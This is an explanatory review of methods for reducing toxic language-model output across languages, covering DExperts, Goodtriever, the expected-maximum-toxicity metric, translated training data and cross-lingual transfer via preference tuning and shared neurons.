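# "From One to Many": reducing toxic language-model output in several languages

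## Two methods for reducing toxic text in English, 2021 to 2023

In *From One to Many*, four researchers from the AI company Cohere and its research lab, Cohere For AI, tested two methods for making a language model write less toxic text in nine languages (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024). Both methods had previously been tested only in English. The researchers asked whether the methods would still work, and whether machine-translated examples could replace the labelled comments that most languages lack.

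A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Usually it draws only from the "nucleus", the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.9, because drawing from the many unlikely tokens makes the text incoherent.

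Models learn these probabilities largely from web pages, and they reproduce the abuse found there, sometimes after a harmless opening. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from English web text and had five models continue them. For 48% of the harmless openings, OpenAI's GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. There was too much text to label by hand, so they used Perspective API, an online classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, though the classifier has biases. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

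### Expected maximum toxicity

The main measure in this literature also comes from Gehman and colleagues. For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations, Perspective scores them all, and only the highest score counts. The average of these highest scores over all N prompts is the expected maximum toxicity, or EMT:

EMT = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the j-th continuation of prompt i, and s is its Perspective score. EMT measures how toxic the worst continuations are, rather than the typical ones. It also rises with the number of continuations. Without a prompt, GPT-2 had an EMT of 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. Two EMT figures are therefore comparable only if the prompts, number of continuations and classifier version all match.

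Perspective's scores are not comparable across languages, so Pozzobon and colleagues added a relative EMT, (A − B)/B, where B is the base model's EMT in a given language and A is the EMT after mitigation. A fall from 0.37 to 0.23 gives −0.14/0.37, or about −0.38, a reduction of 38%. Zero means no change. The ratio does not measure the absolute level of toxicity. A fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 both give about −0.33, though the first model's EMT is still twice as high as the second's.

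Simple remedies did poorly on this measure. When Gehman and colleagues gave every word on a list of slurs and swear words zero probability, GPT-2's EMT on harmless prompts fell only from 0.51 to 0.48. Further training on non-toxic web documents lowered it to 0.37, but such training takes more computation as models grow. DExperts and Goodtriever, the two methods that Pozzobon and colleagues later applied to other languages, leave the base model's weights unchanged and adjust the probabilities of each next token during generation.

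### DExperts: steering with two helper models

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 (that is, continued their training) on comments from a public collection of online comments labelled by human raters. They trained the "anti-expert" on the roughly 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic, and the "expert" on about 1.4 million that no rater had marked as toxic.

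During generation the base model and both helpers process the same context and each produces a set of logits: z from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. The next token comes from the distribution

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α sets the strength of the steering; Liu and colleagues used α = 2. Since logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, the same rule in terms of probabilities is a multiplication:

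p(w) ∝ p_base(w) × (p⁺(w)/p⁻(w))^α

Take three candidate tokens, with α = 2. The base model prefers token A, which is also the token that the toxic helper favours.

| Token | Base | Non-toxic | Toxic | (Non-toxic ÷ toxic)² | Base × factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.875 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.450 | 0.19 |

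Each value in the last column is the token's product divided by the sum of all the products, 2.381. Token A's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. With α = 1 it would be 0.14, and with α = 0 the distribution would be the same as the base model's.

The expert is needed to cancel out the style of online comments, which both it and the anti-expert have learned. A token that merely belongs to that style gets a similar probability from both, so the ratio is close to 1. This leaves mostly the difference between toxic and civil comments. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing components. GPT-2 large had an EMT of 0.527, and text sampled from the expert alone scored only slightly better, at 0.485. Adding only an anti-expert to the base model lowered EMT to 0.352 but raised perplexity from 25 to 52. Perplexity measures how improbable a larger language model rates the text, so lower usually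 means more fluent. With both the expert and the anti-expert, EMT fell to 0.314 and perplexity rose only to 32.

To keep the text fluent, the software discards every token outside the base model's nucleus before combining anything. The helpers can then reorder the plausible tokens but cannot bring back an implausible one.

DExperts works even with limited access to the base model. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and EMT still fell from 0.525 to 0.293. The method also works with little data. Fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes on one GPU, was enough to match the strongest earlier method. The effect was smaller in human ratings than in classifier scores. In paired comparisons on 120 prompts, judges rated the DExperts text as less toxic 10% more often than they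 rated GPT-2's text as less toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. A modest margin is expected because most single continuations are harmless with or without steering, whereas EMT measures the most toxic of 25.

### Goodtriever: steering with two datastores

Goodtriever keeps the formula and replaces the helpers with a lookup. The idea comes from *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019), which improved a language model's predictions without training it further. Its method stored a large number of text contexts, each with the token that followed it. It then retrieved the stored contexts most similar to the current one and used a weighted average to mix the tokens that followed them into the model's own prediction. This kind of average can add probability to the tokens in the store, but it cannot count toxic examples against a token.

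In *GOODTRIEVER*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) built one datastore from toxic comments and another from non-toxic comments, and combined them the way DExperts combines its helper models. They ran each comment through the base model, which computes a hidden state at every position, a long list of numbers that represents the context up to that point. The datastore saves each hidden state as a key and the token that came next as its value. One comment yields about as many entries as it has tokens, and the full datastores held 9.4 million toxic and 41.7 million non-toxic entries.

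During generation the base model computes the hidden state of the current context, f(c), along with its usual logits. A search then finds the k nearest keys in each datastore by Euclidean distance d, with k = 1,024. The tokens attached to these neighbours become a probability distribution:

p_kNN(w | c) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(c))/T), summed over the neighbours i whose stored token is w

A token scores highly if it followed many similar contexts, or a few very similar ones. The temperature T controls how much distance matters. At T = 100, the setting for GPT-2, a neighbour 100 units closer than another counts 2.7 times as much; at T = 500 it counts only 1.2 times as much. A higher T therefore spreads the weight over more neighbours, and in the experiments it kept perplexity down when α was large.

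The non-toxic datastore now supplies z⁺ and the toxic one z⁻, and the next token comes from the same softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)). The calculation in the worked example above stays the same, except that the second and third columns of probabilities come from the datastores.

Pozzobon and colleagues present their 2024 study as a comparison of fine-tuning with retrieval, but neither method changes the base model. The "permanent changes to model weights" that they say DExperts requires are changes to its two helper networks. The study compares steering the base model with a pair of trained networks and steering it with a pair of searchable collections. It does not test ordinary fine-tuning, which would train the base model itself to write less toxic text.

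### What Goodtriever achieved in English

The 2023 experiments used the same 10,000 harmless prompts as the DExperts paper and generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. Goodtriever's retrieval method roughly matched DExperts at reducing toxicity but did not beat it. Goodtriever lowered the EMT of GPT-2 large from 0.39 to 0.22, and DExperts lowered it to 0.21. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 25% to 4% with Goodtriever and to 2% with DExperts. Perplexity was about 27 for both.

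The starting point of 0.39 is much lower than the 0.527 Liu and colleagues reported for the same model on the same prompts. Perspective, the toxicity classifier, had changed between the two measurements. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) had warned that scores from before and after the classifier is retrained can't be compared. For Goodtriever, they therefore rescored the older methods' outputs and reran DExperts.

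Goodtriever's advantage was that it needed less computation. A continuation took 0.0189 seconds, 43% less than the 0.0334 for DExperts, while the unsteered model took 0.0107. Goodtriever also runs one model of 774 million parameters, where DExperts runs three. Pozzobon and colleagues made the speed comparison fairer by timing their own version of DExperts, which ran more than five times as fast as the original code on their machines. The gap still looks larger than it need be, because the parameter count leaves out Goodtriever's datastores, which hold 51 million vectors, and because the version of DExperts they tested used helper models as big as the base model. Liu and colleagues had got slightly less toxic output with helpers of only 124 million parameters. With those, DExperts took about twice as long as plain GPT-2 on Liu and colleagues' hardware, which is not far from Goodtriever's 1.77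 times as long as the unsteered model.

The result held for other base models, with reductions in EMT between 24% (for Meta's OPT with 1.3 billion parameters) and 48% (for GPT-2 small). EMT also stayed at 0.22 when the datastores were cut drastically, to about 640,000 toxic and 857,000 non-toxic tokens, which was encouraging for languages with few labelled comments. EMT fell further, to 0.18, when Perspective rather than human raters sorted the comments, but Perspective was also the classifier that graded the output.

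Pozzobon and colleagues' second argument for retrieval was that abusive language changes, and one can add entries to a datastore without training a model. To test this, they sorted toxic comments into five domains (politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians) of 1,284 to 2,389 comments each, and added one domain at a time. They used 200 toxic comments from each domain as prompts, so the scores start higher than before.

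| Method, after all five domains | EMT |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no mitigation | 0.63 |
| DExperts, fine-tuned on each new domain in turn | 0.46 |
| Goodtriever, new domain added to the datastore | 0.40 |
| DExperts, fine-tuned from scratch on all domains at every step | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning on one domain after another suffers from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. A datastore avoids this because it keeps its old entries. Goodtriever did not quite match helpers retrained on all the data each time, but it came closer to them than to helpers trained on one domain after another, and it required no retraining of any language model. The 2024 study reused this design with languages in place of domains.

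### English mitigation in 2026

DExperts still works as its inventors reported, at least on a small model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) applied the original helpers to GPT-2 small and found that the share of outputs scoring 0.5 or more fell from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts built to draw out hateful stereotypes without slurs, 98.5% of the steered outputs passed. They interpret the 1.5% that failed as a weakness against implicit hate, which is plausible because the anti-expert learned from mostly overt abuse. But they ran only the steered model on these prompts, so the figure does not show how much DExperts helped. They also drew only one continuation per prompt, so their results can't be compared with any EMT above. Generation took ten times as long with steering as without it, a far greater slowdown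 than in the earlier papers, and the code is probably responsible for some of it.

Newer methods reduce toxicity considerably more, on harder tests. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) ran GPT-2 large on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The maximum toxicity over three continuations averaged 0.591 for the base model, 0.527 with DExperts, 0.156 with their own method, TIDE, and 0.116 with DeStein. DeStein shifts the model's internal activations, while TIDE adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt until the continuation scores below 0.5 on Perspective. Both made the text somewhat less fluent. The sampling temperature of 0.1 may have put DExperts at a disadvantage, because the base model then places nearly all its probability on one token and leaves little to reweight. Temperature cannot fully explain the result,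 however, because RAD also reweights tokens and scored between 0.134 and 0.209 in the same setting.

Another approach changes the training text. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite toxic passages into harmless ones with similar meanings, then fine-tuned other models on the result. This reduced EMT from 0.54 to 0.20 for GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.49 under DExperts, and from 0.58 to 0.18 for the larger Falcon-7B, compared with 0.36 under DExperts. The fine-tuned models wrote noticeably more repetitive text, and Detoxify, the classifier used to grade them, had also helped select the rewrites. Even allowing generously for this overlap, DExperts has become a baseline that newer methods beat by a wide margin in English. Goodtriever appears in none of these three comparisons, so how it compares with the newer methods is unknown.

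## The 2024 study: nine languages and translated training data

To extend DExperts and Goodtriever beyond English, Pozzobon and colleagues needed a base model that could generate text in many languages, toxic and non-toxic comments in each language, and a classifier to score the output. The classifier, Perspective, limited the choice of languages most, because the study could only use languages from the 18 it supported at the time.

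"From One to Many" studies nine languages written in five scripts. English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian are high-resource languages, for which plenty of text and labelled data exists. Arabic, Hindi and Korean are mid-resource languages, with moderate amounts of both. The base model was mGPT, whose training text covers 61 languages, including all nine. Most experiments used the version with 1.3 billion parameters.

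### Comments and prompts

The study compares in-language comments, meaning those originally written in the language concerned, with machine translations. The English comments came from CivilComments, the labelled dataset used in the earlier English experiments. For the other five high-resource languages, Pozzobon and colleagues took comments from a 2020 Jigsaw competition on the data-science site Kaggle. They found no comparable comments for the mid-resource languages.

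For its translated data, "From One to Many" took 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic comments from CivilComments and translated them into the other eight languages with NLLB 600M, a small model trained to imitate one with 54.5 billion parameters. Every language therefore had the same comments.

| Language | In-language comments (toxic / non-toxic) | Toxic tokens, in-language | Toxic tokens, translated |
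|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,500 / 10,000 | 136,000 | 118,000 (original English) |
| Italian | 1,637 / 6,857 | 149,000 | 109,000 |
| French | 3,340 / 7,580 | 310,000 | 114,000 |
| Portuguese | 1,748 / 9,264 | 159,000 | 112,000 |
| Spanish | 3,358 / 5,080 | 275,000 | 113,000 |
| Russian | 2,636 / 8,312 | 283,000 | 114,000 |
| Arabic | none | – | 125,000 |
| Hindi | none | – | 305,000 |
| Korean | none | – | 143,000 |

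Hindi has so many tokens because mGPT splits Hindi words into more pieces, not because it has more comments.

Each of Goodtriever's datastores and each of DExperts' helper models draws on comments from every language in the run. Both methods use a steering strength α of 2.

The prompts came from HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences that mention demographic groups, such as "I'm currently an upper-class man." Pozzobon and colleagues sampled 600, translated them with Google Translate and had the model write 25 continuations of each. The EMT figures below can't be compared with the earlier ones for GPT-2 because the prompts and the base model are different.

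### Results with in-language comments

Both methods reduced toxicity in all six high-resource languages. The base model had an average EMT of 0.37. Goodtriever lowered it by 38%, to 0.23, and DExperts lowered it by 28%, to 0.27. In the 2023 English experiments, which used about a hundred times as many English comments, the two methods had performed about equally well.

Goodtriever's reduction in EMT ranged from 23% in Portuguese to 55% in Spanish. DExperts' reduction ranged from 16% in Portuguese to 44% in Russian, the only language where it matched Goodtriever. The number of toxic comments doesn't explain these differences, since Italian had the fewest and Goodtriever still reduced EMT there by 37%.

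Some of Goodtriever's lead may come from tuning. To give stable results and fluent text, DExperts needed a low learning rate, which limits how far each training step moves a network's weights. Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate slightly weakened DExperts' effect on toxicity.

### Results with translated comments

Replacing the in-language comments with translations improved both methods. Across the six high-resource languages, Goodtriever's reduction rose from 38% to 44%, and DExperts' rose from 28% to 32%. In their introduction, Pozzobon and colleagues report the averages over the two methods, a 38% reduction with translated data and 33% with in-language data.

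The improvement is small in absolute terms, about 0.02 of EMT for Goodtriever and 0.015 for DExperts, and "From One to Many" reports no repeated runs that would show how much such figures vary by chance. Translation would have been useful even with equal results, because it can produce labelled comments for languages that have none.

The study comes closest to that situation with the mid-resource languages. For this run, Pozzobon and colleagues used English comments and their translations into Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Portuguese and Russian. The average EMT across the six languages was 0.44 for the base model, 0.28 with Goodtriever and 0.33 with DExperts, which they report as reductions of 36% and 24%.

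| Reduction in EMT | Goodtriever, in-language | DExperts, in-language | Goodtriever, translated | DExperts, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 29% | 46% | 35% |
| Portuguese | 23% | 16% | 37% | 33% |
| Russian | 44% | 44% | 46% | 39% |
| Spanish | 55% | 39% | – | – |
| French | 35% | 24% | – | – |
| Italian | 37% | 24% | – | – |
| Arabic | – | – | 37% | 11% |
| Hindi | – | – | 31% | 14% |
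| Korean | – | – | 25% | 12% |

The translated-data columns come from the run with mid-resource languages, because Pozzobon and colleagues report only an overall figure for translated data in the six high-resource languages.

Goodtriever's lead over DExperts was largest in the mid-resource languages, where it reduced EMT by 31% on average. "From One to Many" gives the DExperts reduction as 13% in one place and 12% in another, and the three figures in its table average 12.3%. The gap was much narrower in English, Portuguese and Russian, where Goodtriever reduced EMT by 43% and DExperts by 36%. In the mid-resource languages, Goodtriever led when every language had the same comments, but DExperts led when each language had different ones.

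Pozzobon and colleagues conclude that translation is also effective for mid-resource languages. Translated comments clearly did better than no mitigation, at least with Goodtriever. The study had no comments by Arabic, Hindi or Korean speakers to compare, so it is unknown whether those would have worked better than translations.

### Toxicity lost in translation

Pozzobon and colleagues had expected translated comments to work less well than in-language ones, because the in-language sets contain more text and translation seemed to remove some of the toxicity that the methods learn from.

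To measure how much toxicity is lost in translation, the researchers translated 1,000 toxic English comments into Russian, Hindi, Portuguese, Arabic and Korean and scored the results with Perspective. Toxicity scores fell in every language except Portuguese. The researchers then translated the comments back into English. Most scores fell further, but the comments translated from Russian regained some of their toxicity.

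A lower score in Hindi doesn't prove that the Hindi text is milder, because Perspective scores some languages more harshly than others. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that it rates German content as more toxic than content in other languages, even when comparing translations of the same text. The back-translations are better evidence, since Perspective scores English both times. However, they probably exaggerate the loss of toxicity, because they have been translated twice and the training comments only once.

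### Why translated comments may have done better

Pozzobon and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that translated comments resemble Perspective's training data, much of which, they write, was translated from English. Steering with such comments would then push the model away from the wordings that Perspective penalises. If so, part of the advantage is an artefact of the measurement, and human readers might not notice that part.

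"From One to Many" cites as evidence a description of Perspective's multilingual classifier by Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. That description only partly applies to the comparison. Jigsaw did train the classifier on comments from Perspective's users, "translated to multiple languages" and labelled by human annotators, and the 38 million records included far more English than any other language. But when Jigsaw launched the classifier in December 2021, it served only ten new languages. The languages Perspective already supported, including all six high-resource languages in the comparison, kept their older models.

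Lees and colleagues do not say whether the older models had also learned from translations. They planned to move the remaining languages to the new classifier over time, and Jigsaw may have done so before the 2024 study. The explanation is therefore still possible, but the source cited for it does not establish it. It fits Arabic and Korean better, since neither had a production-quality model before the new classifier, but the study has no in-language results for those two languages. Grading the output with human raters or a second classifier would have tested the explanation directly, and the study used neither.

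Pozzobon and colleagues also suggest that the two sets of comments differ in toxicity. They could have checked this by scoring both sets with Perspective one language at a time, which would avoid the problem of comparing scores across languages, but they report no such scores.

The sets differ in origin. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the non-English competition comments come from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. A comment is labelled toxic if most annotators rated it toxic, so the non-toxic comments can include some that a minority found abusive. The original DExperts expert learned only from comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. If the 2024 study kept that rule when it sampled CivilComments, its translated data separates toxic from non-toxic text more cleanly than the competition data does.

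The talk-page comments are also much longer. Dividing tokens by comments gives an average of 82 to 107 tokens per toxic comment in the five non-English in-language sets, compared with 36 to 38 in the translated sets. Goodtriever stores every token of a toxic comment in the toxic datastore, including the harmless ones. A short insult is probably a purer example of toxicity than a long, insulting complaint about an article, so more tokens need not mean more useful data.

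The prompts may favour translated data too. They are short, personal English sentences put through a machine translator, and are probably closer in style to translated English comments than to arguments between Wikipedia editors. Goodtriever works by finding similar contexts, so it would benefit most from this similarity.

The number of examples may be another reason. The translated sets have 3,000 toxic comments per language, while the in-language sets have 1,637 for Italian, 1,748 for Portuguese and 2,636 for Russian. Quantity can't be the reason for Spanish and French, which have more than 3,000 in-language comments each.

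The results for individual languages are only suggestive, because the in-language and translated columns in the table come from runs with different sets of languages. Portuguese changed most, with the reduction in toxicity rising from 23% to 37% for Goodtriever and from 16% to 33% for DExperts. Portuguese had few in-language toxic comments and was the only language whose toxicity scores did not fall in translation, so either the quantity of the translated data or its toxicity could explain the change. In Russian, where a general advantage of translated text should also have appeared, Goodtriever gained only two percentage points and DExperts lost five.

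The English comments were nearly the same in both runs, so English serves as a useful control. DExperts' toxicity reduction in English still rose from 29% to 35%. That six-point rise, evidently due to chance or to the changed data for other languages, is larger than the four points DExperts gained from translation overall. The safest reading is that translated comments worked about as well as these particular in-language comments, and perhaps slightly better. The results don't show that translation itself improves training data.

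### Better and worse translators

If translation loses toxicity, a better translator might give better mitigation. Pozzobon and colleagues tested this with three translation models, in rising order of quality: M2M 418M, NLLB 600M and NLLB 1.3B. They measured quality with chrF++, which counts the character sequences and words that a translation shares with a reference, in this case Google Translate's output. They then built Goodtriever datastores in one language at a time, with mGPT 1.3B as the base model.

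| chrF++ for toxic comments | M2M 418M | NLLB 600M | NLLB 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 58.7 | 61.1 | 64.8 |
| Russian | 47.7 | 51.1 | 56.9 |
| Hindi | 50.3 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| Arabic | 43.0 | 46.8 | 49.8 |

Better translations consistently led to less toxic output only in Portuguese. In Russian, Hindi and Arabic, the middle translator, NLLB 600M, generally gave the best mitigation. Goodtriever still reduced toxicity with the weakest translator, which is encouraging for anyone who can't run a large translation model.

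However, the test covers a fairly narrow range of translation quality, since all three translators are reasonably good in these languages. chrF++ also doesn't directly measure whether toxicity survives translation, which matters most here. A translation that turns a slur into a mild reproach may lose only a few points if the rest matches the reference. Toxic comments may be harder to translate, since they matched Google's version less closely than non-toxic ones did for all three models and all five languages scored. Korean had by far the lowest scores, around 30 to 35 for toxic comments, and was also where Goodtriever did worst among the mid-resource languages. It is hard to tell whether the two are connected, because Korean script writes a whole syllable in each character, which makes its chrF++ scores hard to compare with those of other languages.

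### Larger models and datastores

Goodtriever worked about equally well on a model ten times as large. With the same six languages as in the mid-resource run, it lowered the EMT of the 13-billion-parameter mGPT from 0.46 to 0.30, a 35% reduction, compared with 36% for the smaller model. The effect was somewhat weaker in Arabic (30%, down from 37%) and somewhat stronger in Portuguese (40%, up from 37%). Pozzobon and colleagues did not run DExperts at this size, so the study does not show which method works better on larger models.

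Enlarging the 13-billion-parameter model's datastore from 13,000 comments to 30,000, of which 10,000 were toxic, left EMT at about 0.29.

A separate experiment in Portuguese tested a much wider range of datastore sizes, again with translated comments and the smaller mGPT. With 10 million toxic tokens in the datastore, raising the number of non-toxic tokens from 100,000 to 5 million lowered EMT from 0.50 to 0.38. Beyond 10 million non-toxic tokens, EMT rose again, reaching 0.42 at 40 million. Toxic examples reached diminishing returns much sooner. With 40 million non-toxic tokens, 50,000 toxic tokens gave an EMT of 0.39, slightly better than 10 million did, while 10,000 gave 0.46. These results make it less surprising that the larger model gained so little, since its non-toxic comments had only doubled.

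The Portuguese experiment is also the only one for which the published paper gives figures on text quality. Pozzobon and colleagues measured fluency as perplexity under mGPT 1.3B, and diversity as the number of distinct words and short word sequences relative to the length of the text. They used both measures to choose settings at which Goodtriever and DExperts produced equally good text, but they report no scores for the main comparisons, so readers can't check how close the match was.

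In Portuguese, the least toxic output was not the most fluent. The two datastores with an EMT of 0.38 had perplexities of 47 and 38, while the one with 40 million non-toxic and 1 million toxic tokens had an EMT of 0.39 and a perplexity of only 14. Diversity was about the same in all three cases, between 0.57 and 0.61 distinct words per generated token. A large supply of non-toxic text seems to matter for fluency as well as for toxicity. However, these perplexities are a lenient measure of fluency because they were computed with mGPT 1.3B, the same model whose output Goodtriever was steering.

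## Does mitigation in one language carry over to others? Findings from 2024 to 2026

In the experiments described so far, each method used comments in every language it was tested on, so the results can't show how much a language benefits from its own comments and how much from the others'. This matters because if English comments alone made Korean output less toxic, nobody would need to translate them.

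### Adding one language at a time

To measure this cross-lingual transfer, Pozzobon and colleagues added the six high-resource languages one at a time and recorded EMT in all six after each addition. They used two orders, one starting with English and the other with French. At each step they fine-tuned DExperts' helper models from scratch on all the comments added so far and rebuilt Goodtriever's search index. The whole sequence took about two days to compute for DExperts and one for Goodtriever.

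They summarise each step with a measure they call the cross-lingual mitigation effect, or CLME. When language j is added at step i, its CLME is

CLMEᵢ,ⱼ = Σ (EMTᵢ₋₁,ₖ − EMTᵢ,ₖ), summed over every language k in the experiment except j

If adding Spanish lowers EMT by 0.02 in English and 0.03 in French, raises it by 0.01 in Portuguese and leaves Italian and Russian unchanged, the CLME of Spanish is 0.04. A negative value means the new comments made output in the other languages more toxic overall.

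| Step | English-first order | DExperts | Goodtriever | French-first order | DExperts | Goodtriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | 0.28 | 0.09 | French | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Russian | 0.03 | 0.02 | Portuguese | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| 3 | Italian | 0.00 | 0.01 | English | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 4 | French | 0.02 | −0.02 | Italian | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Portuguese | 0.00 | 0.05 | Spanish | 0.11 | 0.20 |
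| 6 | Spanish | 0.01 | 0.03 | Russian | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | 0.34 | 0.18 | | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Pozzobon and colleagues conclude that DExperts transfers more strongly across languages than Goodtriever. The sums support this conclusion when English comes first in the language order, but Goodtriever is slightly ahead when French comes first.

The sums are a poor measure of transfer in any case, because CLME also counts languages that already have comments of their own. When Spanish comments are added at step 5, a fall in French EMT counts as a cross-lingual effect, even though French comments have been included since step 1. CLME also depends on the order in which languages are added. It includes a reduction in Spanish toxicity that French comments produce before any Spanish comments are added, but not the same reduction if Spanish comments are added first and produce it themselves.

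The first step gives much cleaner evidence because the other five languages have no comments yet. With DExperts, English comments alone lowered EMT in those five languages by an average of 0.056, and French comments alone by 0.052. These are about half the reduction of 0.10 to 0.12 that DExperts achieved with comments in all six languages. Goodtriever's averages were 0.018 and 0.038, roughly an eighth and a quarter of its full effect. So DExperts seems to transfer more to languages for which it has no examples.

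We would expect this from how the methods work. DExperts' helpers are language models, and fine-tuning one on English can change how it handles French. Goodtriever can only favour or penalise tokens that appear in its datastores, and an English datastore contains few Russian tokens. French shares many word fragments with Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, which may be why Goodtriever transferred better from French than from English. Pozzobon and colleagues also feared that Goodtriever would write worse text in languages missing from its datastores, but they did not find this.

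After the first step, the values are too unstable to show which languages help the others most. Under Goodtriever, Portuguese lowered the summed EMT of the other languages by 0.05 in one order and raised it by 0.06 in the other. Spanish contributed 0.03 and 0.20. The study tried only two of the 720 possible orders.

The order in which languages were added also affected the toxicity of the output. Between the two orders, EMT in a given language differed by an average of 0.10 with DExperts and 0.03 with Goodtriever. DExperts' difference is as large as its average reduction with in-language comments. If these differences were measured after all six languages had been added, they are surprising, because both orders end with the same comments. Goodtriever's 0.03 would then be mostly noise from sampling and approximate search. DExperts' larger difference could arise if its helpers were trained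 on the languages in sequence, so that the last ones had the most influence.

### The same comments or different ones

The main experiments used parallel data, in which every language had the same translated comments. Pozzobon and colleagues also tried non-parallel data, translating a different set of English comments into each language. They again added the languages one at a time.

When the translated comments differed between languages, DExperts' reduction in EMT rose from 12% to 43% in the mid-resource languages (Arabic, Hindi and Korean) and from 36% to 38% in the high-resource languages. Goodtriever did better with parallel data. Its reduction in the high-resource languages fell from 43% to 38% when the comments differed, which left the two methods level there. In the mid-resource languages, DExperts' 43% was well above the 31% that Goodtriever achieved with parallel data. With translated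 comments, Goodtriever therefore led only when every language had the same ones. It also led with in-language comments, though, and those differed between languages.

Pozzobon and colleagues explain that fine-tuning a model in one language can improve its representations of others, whereas retrieval has no such mechanism. DExperts' CLME was indeed higher with non-parallel data. But with six languages, the non-parallel data also contained 18,000 distinct toxic comments instead of 3,000, and 60,000 distinct non-toxic ones instead of 10,000, so DExperts may simply have benefited from seeing more examples. A run with 18,000 parallel toxic comments per language would help separate the two explanations.

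I would expect either explanation to predict a clearer gain in the high-resource languages than two percentage points.

Chance may also have contributed. The difference of 0.10 between the two language orders would amount to about 23 percentage points on the base model's EMT of 0.44, so a single run of DExperts isn't enough to establish the size of the improvement. Still, anyone using DExperts has little reason to choose parallel data, since parallel and non-parallel data require translating the same number of comments.

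### Training the base model in English only

A few months after the 2024 study, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) at Brown University reported much stronger transfer with a method that changes the base model itself. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, making the preferred one more probable and the other less so. They trained on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one.

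One of their models was the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT that Pozzobon and colleagues had used. Its average EMT over 17 languages fell 69%, from 0.502 to 0.157. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The text became somewhat less fluent, with perplexity rising from 18.7 to 23.7.

Five other models also improved, though the larger ones did so less. EMT fell by 51% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and by 46% for Aya-23, a multilingual model of the same size. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to their training procedure, which adjusted less than 2% of the parameters in the larger models but all of them in mGPT.

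The 69% isn't directly comparable with the result from the first step of the language-order experiment, in which English comments alone lowered mGPT's EMT in other languages by about 15% under DExperts. Li and colleagues used prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic sentence openings, while the 2024 study used template sentences about demographic groups. A model can reduce its EMT on toxic openings by not continuing the abuse, which is a different task from continuing a neutral sentence. The languages and the amount of training data also differed. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same prompts and languages.

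### Toxic neurons shared between languages

Li and colleagues also investigated why English training affects other languages. They looked at the part of each mGPT layer called the MLP, whose output is a sum over thousands of neurons:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ σ(kⱼ · x) vⱼ

Here x is the hidden state, kⱼ is the pattern that neuron j detects, and the activation function σ determines how strongly the neuron responds to a match. The response scales the vector vⱼ, which makes certain tokens more probable.

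To find the neurons responsible for toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from mGPT's hidden states. They selected the 100 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the direction the classifier learned. Of these, 36 were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Some of the 36 promoted related words in several languages. One raised the probability of sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and Italian.

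The researchers then directly reduced the activations of the 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, which cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Increasing the activations of just four of them made mGPT complete "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO training in English, the 36 neurons were less active in every language tested. This is good evidence that some of the same neurons in mGPT help produce toxic text in different languages, and that training in English can suppress them.

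These shared neurons could also explain why DExperts transferred better than Goodtriever at the first step. After fine-tuning on toxic English comments, a multilingual helper may use them more, and so assign higher probability to toxic words in French as well. Nobody has examined the helpers for this effect.

Because languages share machinery within a model, the effects of harmful training can also carry over. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes research in which fine-tuning a model on a small toxic dataset in one language undid its safety training in others.

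### Which languages benefit

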